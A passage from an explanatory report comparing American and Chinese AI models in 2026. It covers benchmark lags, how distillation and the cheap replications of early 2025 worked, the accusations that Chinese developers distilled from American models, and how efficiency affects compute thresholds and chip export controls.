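| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 71% |

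V4 Pro has nearly caught up on benchmarks where scores are close to 100%, as Fogelson and colleagues would expect, but is far behind on those where models still have plenty of room to improve. This also explains most of CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that aren't fully public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for them.

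The eight-month figure still deserves some caution. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas but used only one benchmark each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, so each of those benchmarks could count for much more than any one mathematics test. They also produced two of V4 Pro's three worst results. CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers chip controls against China. On the other hand, CAISI compared only publicly released models, so it could understate the lead of companies that use stronger models privately.

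CAISI found a smaller cost advantage for DeepSeek than the company's reputation suggests. For comparison, it chose OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price, which scored 749. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. That is a modest advantage compared with January 2025, when R1's price per output token was about a 27th of o1's. OpenAI had also learned to make cheap models, which is an example of the performance effect in a different part of the market.

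### Months and percentages

Other measurements make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI put it at 2.7% in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

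A percentage gap can be misleading because it depends on where the scale starts. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro's score is 37% lower than GPT-5.5's. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 4%, even though each model's odds of solving each task would be the same. It therefore makes little sense to compare Stanford's 2.7% with CAISI's 37%, or to assume that a 3% gap means two models are nearly equal. Changes over time on one consistent index are more informative, and Bloomberg Intelligence's figures suggest that Chinese models did narrow the gap during the first half of 2026.

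Lags in months are easier to compare, and several newer estimates are shorter than eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight Chinese model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its cybersecurity skills resembled those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills and found a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

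Estimates in the press vary more. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, took its figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that open models were three to six months behind and that "the moat is shrinking". But in late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as far as nine months behind as American restrictions tightened.

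| Follower | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | General ability | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | General ability | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | General ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Barry) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Chinese open-weight models (Tom's Hardware) | Mozilla's comparison | 4 months |

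These figures don't show a clear trend. Evaluators use different tests, and their results depend on which American model they treat as equivalent. The lag also changes suddenly whenever somebody releases a major model. It is shortest on the day a follower catches up with an old model, then grows until the next release.

The developers trailing the frontier have changed more than their distance from it. In late 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. On demanding software and cybersecurity tasks, it was still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were already several months old. By summer 2026 both Z.ai and Moonshot had models competing to be China's best, so China's position no longer depended on a single unusually efficient company.

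Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that came third on a general index in July 2026, also shows how much the choice of task matters. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested it for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test, the American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, while K3 did not achieve it on any. A buyer might see little difference between these models in everyday programming, but the difference could be decisive for the hardest work.

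### What followers and leaders spend

Moonshot built K3 by scaling up known methods. According to TechInformed, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Even at one byte per parameter, storing it takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a small organisation that downloads the weights may have to pay someone else to run them.

In its technical report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this by scaling up. DeepSeek had good reason to present efficiency as enough, so this admission is fairly strong evidence that it wasn't, at least for general knowledge. R1 had shown the same weakness a year earlier.

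American companies have meanwhile increased their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to a tally by Tom's Hardware, and planned to spend over $700 billion in 2026. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they expected efficient models to reduce demand for chips were therefore wrong about the next two years.

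The spending shows that executives expect more computing to be profitable, but not that a strong model requires it. Much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers, including non-AI customers, and final training runs use only a small part of the computing that AI companies buy. The totals also fit the critics' explanation that large companies favour the approach their rivals can't afford. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that revenue is a better guide, since companies can keep increasing their training budgets only if customers pay enough for the improvement.

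The lag in months also cannot show whether the extra money is well spent, because it changes little with budgets. In the formula above, doubling the leader's advantage from tenfold to twentyfold lengthens an eight-month lag to only about ten and a half months, and evaluators' estimates of the lag already differ by more than that increase.

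## How much do cheap models owe to copying larger ones?

A developer can save money by training its model on a better model's answers. In 2026 American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a huge scale. Copying explains some of the most striking claims about cheap AI, such as the claim that a reasoning model cost less than $450 to train. It probably explains much less of the low training cost of DeepSeek's V3, although the company has not released the data needed to check this.

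### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a better model, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, collects its answers and any written reasoning it shows, and discards the bad ones. A program can check final answers in mathematics against known solutions and run the teacher's code against a set of tests. The developer then fine-tunes the student, which means continuing its training on the small set of answers that remain.

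Fine-tuning pushes the student to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. If the answer has T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the training software reduces

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student rated 50% likely adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it rated 90% likely adds only 0.11.

Strictly, distillation means matching the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text, so a competitor has to train on the text instead. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text, but nearly everyone now uses it.

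DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, which uses no teacher model. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training and received one score for each. Distillation gives much more guidance per answer because the student learns from every token, and the average example in DeepSeek's distillation data was about 5,400 tokens long. The student can also learn from problems it can't yet solve, whereas reinforcement learning gets nothing from a question if every attempt fails. But reinforcement learning can find methods that no teacher has shown the model.

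### What survives shrinking

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek's researchers distilled R1 into six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. They trained these models on the 800,000 examples they had assembled for R1 itself, about 4.3 billion tokens, and used no reinforcement learning. For the model with 32 billion parameters, two or three passes through the examples take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the number in V3's main training run.

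The table compares the Qwen students with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. AIME and MATH are both sets of competition mathematics problems, but AIME's are much harder.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
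| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

Distillation preserves routine mathematics best. The smallest student has about 1/450 of R1's parameters but keeps 86% of its MATH score, though only 36% of its AIME score. On GPQA, the science test, the percentage it keeps overstates its ability, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. The smallest student easily beats GPT-4o in mathematics but trails it by 16 points in science.

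A likely explanation is that reasoning habits, such as checking a step and going back, take fewer parameters to store than facts do. The largest Llama student, with 70 billion parameters, fits this pattern. It scored slightly lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME, at 70.0%, but higher on GPQA, at 65.2%.

The students in the table differ in more than size, though. The two smallest started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which probably raised their mathematics scores and may have lowered their science scores. DeepSeek also tested the students only on mathematics, science and programming, so the results don't show how much of R1's writing ability or general knowledge they learned.

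The 32-billion-parameter student needs nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The student's main advantage is that it takes up about a twentieth of the memory. Smaller students also need less arithmetic, and their users can use some of the saved computation for extra attempts. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each AIME question 64 times and DeepSeek scored only its most common answer, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, higher than R1's score on a single attempt.

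### Could the small models have taught themselves?

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

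Distillation gave better results on every test. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still do worse than distilled ones. But the comparison leaves out the resources needed to build the teacher model, R1, which had to be trained first from a much larger base model.

DeepSeek's failed experiments show why the base model matters. Its researchers first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As the models' answers got longer, they became repetitive rather than better reasoned. The method worked well on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

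In a later test in the same paper, however, reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So a small model can improve through reinforcement learning if its earlier training has prepared it well. It still scored far below the 55.5% achieved by a model of the same size trained to copy R1.

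### The cheap replications of early 2025

Several university teams announced low-cost reasoning models in January and February 2025, and two of the best known relied on distillation. Press reports often treated the low-cost models as proof that anyone could now build advanced AI.

*Sky-T1*, published shortly before R1 by the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, describes training a model for less than $450. The team generated answers with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, discarded the incorrect ones, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the rest in a consistent format. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples then took 19 hours on eight H100 chips.

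The team said Sky-T1 was on par with o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released. That was true in mathematics and roughly true in programming. On AIME, Sky-T1 scored 43.3% and o1-preview 40.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. But on GPQA, Sky-T1 scored 56.8% and o1-preview 75.2%. NovaSky also found that the method only modestly improved models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

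In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used even less data. They asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to answer about 59,000 questions, then removed any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They chose 1,000 examples from the rest, covering varied topics and favouring questions that had led Gemini to reason at length. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at the price per chip-hour that NovaSky paid.

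Muennighoff and colleagues also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, which often led it to find a mistake. The model's AIME score was 26.7% before fine-tuning, 50.0% after it, and 56.7% with this trick. The R1 student of the same size scored 72.6%, but DeepSeek trained it on 800 times as many examples.

Only 54% of Gemini's answers in the final 1,000 examples were correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. A thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, can't have taught the student much new mathematics. The student must have learned most of what it knew during Qwen's original training, and the examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge over many steps.

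*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to small Qwen2.5 models, without using distillation. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team had reproduced DeepSeek's "viral AI chatbot". Jiayi Pan, who led the work, had claimed only that they had reproduced R1-Zero in Countdown, a game in which players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The project showed that a small model can learn by trial and error to solve one kind of puzzle, where checking an answer is trivial.

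| Project | Starting model | Method | Training cost | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 answers from QwQ | Under $450 | o1-preview's mathematics and most of its programming |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 answers from Gemini | About $20 | o1-preview's mathematics |
| TinyZero | Small Qwen2.5 models | Reinforcement learning | Under $30 | R1-Zero's method, on one number game |

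These sums cover only the last step. They exclude the cost of building QwQ and Gemini, and of pretraining Qwen2.5, which Alibaba paid for before releasing the model for free. The $20 for s1 also excludes the cost of generating the 59,000 answers with Gemini and of using Anthropic's Claude to grade and sort questions. The projects are good evidence that a developer with a strong open model can add reasoning to it cheaply, but they don't show what it would cost to build a comparable model from scratch.

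### How much computing does copying save?

Distillation saves a company much less than the replications suggest if it is trying to match the best models across many tasks. Epoch AI estimated that distillation makes training several times more efficient, but warned that the evidence is patchy.

The estimated benefit of distillation for the models trained on R1's outputs depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that matching their MATH scores without distillation would take hundreds or thousands of times more pretraining compute, but matching their GPQA scores would take only several times more. Epoch AI therefore looked for models that kept a broader range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold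 reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although mini models are often much worse at recalling facts.

Epoch AI gave several reasons for caution. A student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher probably can't match its breadth of ability. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in ordinary use. Leading companies can keep their best models private or offer them only to chosen customers. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

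The lag between Chinese models and the leading ones gives another rough check on how much copying helps. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing should trail by seven to ten months. If copying made only the follower's training four times as efficient, its disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold and the lag to about three or four months. Most recent estimates for Chinese models are between four and nine months. Either copying has raised these companies' efficiency less than fourfold overall, or they have less than a tenth of the leaders' computing.

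### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation shortly after R1's release. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' capabilities. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had detected new, disguised ways around its defences.

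Anthropic published more detail eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
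|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, use of tools and computers, images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its staff allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, and to grade answers against a marking scheme. The written reasoning would provide training examples for a reasoning model. A developer can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so Claude would have helped DeepSeek's models learn by trial and error as well as by imitation.

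The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. Epoch AI thought MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. At the same average length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total 1.2 billion tokens, but s1 shows that a small, well-chosen set of examples can greatly improve a model.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, account records and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Claims this specific would be risky to invent. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the findings to argue for chip export controls, and outsiders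 can't inspect its account records.

The US government then took up the complaint. In April, White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department sent a cable warning other governments about models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

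On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that V3's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost excludes data DeepSeek acquired through malicious distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that the agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

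Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American companies routinely distill their own models. The American complaint is about fake accounts and breaches of the companies' terms of service.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The practice is therefore real and widespread, but people disagree about its importance. The American agencies treat it as the core of these companies' strategy. Epoch AI considers it the most promising of several ways for a company short of computing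 to keep up, but probably not enough on its own. Even with several-fold savings, a company still needs a great deal of its own computing and engineering.

### Did V3 and R1 depend on American models?

In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek said it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's output during the final phase of pretraining, when developers often switch to their best data.

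Indirect copying of this kind would have helped any company that collected web pages after ChatGPT became popular, including American ones, so it can't easily explain why V3 was cheaper than its American rivals.

The dates also limit what deliberate copying could have contributed to V3. DeepSeek's web data ended in July 2024, and American agencies say its copying campaigns began late that year, around the time of V3's main training run. Distilled answers could more easily have entered V3's final tuning, which DeepSeek describes less specifically. That stage cost only $10,000 of the reported $5.6 million, though it can have a large effect on how a model behaves.

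At OpenAI's price of $60 per million tokens, buying 4 billion tokens of o1's output would have cost about $240,000, or 4% of V3's reported total cost. A company that copies a model saves money mainly because someone else has already paid to create the original.

R1 has attracted the more direct accusation. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. But OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, which made it hard to copy directly. DeepSeek also offered some evidence that its method works without a reasoning model to imitate. To test this, it ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME exam, against 4.6% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version.

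This shows that a model can learn to reason at length without having seen o1's answers, but it doesn't prove that R1's training data contained none of them. Just Security concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is a fair conclusion about Chinese developers as a group by 2026. For V3, engineering accounts for most of the saving that outsiders can check, because the model's design determines how many operations each token takes and distillation doesn't change that number.

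### What copying means for each theory

A model trained on a large model's outputs shows that a capability is cheap to copy, but not that it was cheap to create. Critics who argue that scale is unnecessary therefore can't rely on s1 or Sky-T1, and can rely on DeepSeek only to the extent that V3 and R1 didn't depend on American models. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that distillation is economical, but going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

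Copying strengthens Marcus's claim that no company has a moat. If a competitor can reproduce a useful share of a model's abilities by buying a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of its answers, the company that spent billions on research has little time to recover its money. The American companies' complaints also support him, since the companies would have little reason to object if copying didn't work.

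Safety researchers see distillation as a clear example of the access effect. It fits their expectation that the largest developers reach new capabilities first and others follow cheaply. But distillation also makes a model's own training compute a less reliable indicator of its abilities, because a student model can acquire skills that took far more compute to develop.

Copying alone also makes it hard for a student model to outperform its teacher, though it sometimes does slightly better. Sky-T1 beat QwQ on GPQA by about four points, perhaps because NovaSky had removed QwQ's wrong answers from the training data. Reinforcement learning can then improve a student further, but DeepSeek left that step to others.

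The two theories predict different outcomes if leading companies stopped selling access to their best models. If followers depend heavily on copying, they should fall further behind. If they kept pace without new models to copy, that would be much stronger evidence than R1 that a developer can do without the largest budgets. Open models make this hard to test, because anyone can still download a model as good as R1 and train on its outputs.

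## Do efficient models defeat controls on computing power?

Efficient models weaken every control on computing power, but some much more than others. Legal thresholds based on training compute weaken fastest, because each year developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Chip export limits hold up better, although they only delay a capability. A newer idea is pacing, in which the leading developers deliberately slow down. Whether this can work depends largely on how much the developers behind them rely on the leaders' models.

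### Thresholds set in operations

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They have to test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold have to report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

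V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, exceeds the European threshold. Yet V3 is probably the stronger model, so a rule based on capability would rank it above GPT-4. V3 came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, according to Amodei, outscored the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks.

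This will keep happening. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a capability that first takes F₀ operations will take only F₁ after

t = ln(F₀ / F₁) / ln g

years. At Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ after ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months. That is slightly too fast for this purpose, because Amodei's figure seems to include better hardware, which makes each operation cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The estimates for algorithms alone start at about threefold a year and go much higher.

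| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to V3's total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 37 months |
| 4 times | 20 months | 30 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 23 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 18 months |

Compute thresholds would probably still cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, because the largest training runs are most likely to get there first, but they might not cover later developers. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computation needed to reproduce it falls fourfold each year, a developer could do so below California's threshold after 14 months and below the European one after 34.

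Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, had made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed number to be useful. For example, Meta's small Llama 3 8B model, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with over 20 times as many parameters. Falcon had used only about five times as much training compute, because Meta trained its model on far more text. Hooker also noted that developers can improve a finished model without adding to its training compute by letting it reason for longer, use tools or choose among several answers. R1's success a few months later made this objection more pressing.

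Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, at almost no cost, and outsiders can check the estimate to some extent. Test results are a better guide to danger, but nobody has them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then evaluations to decide what precautions those models need.

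The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker preferred thresholds that move with the field, combined with other measures of risk, and Heim and Koessler agreed that compute is a crude proxy. If a compute threshold flags a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, but if it misses a dangerous one, the model may not be examined further. Efficiency causes the second kind of mistake, so a compute threshold used as a first filter is good for spotting new capabilities at the frontier but poor for keeping track of old ones.

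Updating the threshold doesn't solve this, because a regulator who wants to watch only the frontier has to raise it as the largest training runs grow, while one who wants to keep covering a particular capability has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ within three years. That is half of V3's total, and the threshold would then cover many ordinary models.

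Efficiency gains erode compute thresholds, but developers behind the frontier partly offset this by using more compute to keep up. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If DeepSeek's training compute had grown at that rate from V3 onwards, its models would have passed the European threshold after about eight months and would reach California's after a little over two years. A fixed threshold can therefore continue to cover developers who want to stay near the frontier, but not those content with last year's capabilities.

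### How lawmakers have adapted

The EU's threshold is flexible. Models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model below it that has comparable capabilities or reach. The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission could use these powers to cover a model like V3, but only if someone recognizes what the model can do.

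In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on counting compute. They include the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which at first sight closes the gap that distillation opens. But generating the data takes very little. R1 uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so writing the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for its distilled models would take

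2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about 1/30,000 of the European threshold. Even if DeepSeek had discarded ten answers for each one it kept, the total would hardly matter. Nearly all the computing behind a distilled model's skill went into training its teacher, and a rule that leaves this out will treat the student as a small model.

As a rule of thumb, the guidelines also give a developer's duties to a company that modifies someone else's model if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used well under 1% of the compute that went into the original Qwen model.

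New York's legislature made an unusually clear attempt to cover capabilities passed from one model to another by distillation. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The definition also included models distilled from such a model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in computing. That threshold was far too high to cover cheap copies such as Sky-T1, which cost less than $450. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, nearly as many as V3's whole main training run used.

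Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This revenue threshold matters more for small developers than any definition of distillation, because a start-up that copied a frontier model for a few thousand dollars would be exempt from those duties even if the law counted its model as a frontier model.

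A revenue test makes sense if the aim is to make rich companies careful, since they can afford the precautions and usually reach new capabilities first. It doesn't help once a dangerous capability has spread. Compute thresholds are still useful as an early warning, but regulators need another way to deal with later models.

### Do export controls matter more when chips go further?

American export controls limit the number and quality of chips that Chinese companies can get. After R1, some people argued that the controls had become pointless because DeepSeek had shown how much a company could do with fewer chips. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion, writing that developers would spend any savings on better models, so chips would still limit how good the best models could be.

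He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips by then. If China had them too, he thought it might direct more of its talent and money to military uses and take a commanding lead. He thought only well-enforced controls could prevent that, and that getting more out of each chip was no reason to lift them.

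Amodei also thought that the number of chips involved made such controls enforceable. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and some of them had probably been smuggled. But he argued that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He wrote that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

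Amodei's own figures suggest a limit to this argument. If better algorithms alone triple efficiency each year, a task that takes a million chips now will take about 111,000 in two years and 37,000 in three. After about 33 months it will take 50,000, which he accepted a country could obtain despite the controls. So export controls can delay a rival from reaching a given capability, but efficiency gains will eventually reduce the number of chips it needs to one small enough to hide.

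The leader would have made further progress in the meantime. A country with 20 times as many chips still has 20 times as many after both sides adopt a better algorithm. Export controls are therefore much better suited to preserving a lead than to stopping a rival from gaining any particular capability. Amodei cared mainly about the lead, because he thought AI systems might help their owners extend it. For someone worried about a fixed danger, such as AI that can help make a pathogen, a delay of two or three years is useful only if people use it to prepare.

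Anthropic has kept making the case since. In testimony to the US Senate in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's later paper on two scenarios for 2028 attributes the United States and its allies' large lead in computing partly to export controls.

It is hard to say how much export controls have contributed to Chinese companies' shortage of computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage to limited capital as well as to the controls. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend an average of about $175 billion each in 2026. That tenfold difference would leave Chinese companies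 far behind even if they could buy any chip they wanted. But some of the difference may result from the controls, since companies have less reason to raise money for chips they aren't allowed to buy.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

The main objection to export controls after R1 was that they had backfired. If Hao was right that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to find better methods, the controls had helped create the competitor they were meant to hold back.

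Amodei rejected this. He thought DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had, so the company was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than they were. He wrote that its success came from very talented engineers and that the controls were not the main reason they innovated. He also denied that DeepSeek's mixture of chips showed the controls had failed. The H800s had probably arrived before the government banned them in October 2023, and the H20s were still legal, though he thought they shouldn't be. He reasoned that if the controls had had no effect, all of DeepSeek's chips would have been H100s.

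He is more convincing about the quantity of chips than about their quality. The H800 existed only because of American rules, and DeepSeek's engineers had to design V3's training around its slow connections, so the controls clearly affected what they worked on. Other savings, such as 8-bit training and the mixture of experts, would have appealed to any company that pays for its own chips.

Amodei's two claims are also in some tension. If DeepSeek was hardly short of chips, the controls had not yet restricted it much, and its success is weak evidence of what a company can do under real scarcity. Amodei more or less accepted this, since he expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. The gap did become very large for some companies, such as MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic outspent both on computing, and OpenAI outspent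 them by even more.

Even if scarcity did cause the innovations, the controls did not necessarily help China relative to the United States. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies could use them on far more chips. People anywhere in the world with little computing power of their own gained the most. For anyone who worries about proliferation, that is a drawback of the controls, though not the one most opponents had in mind.

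### Tighter controls in 2026

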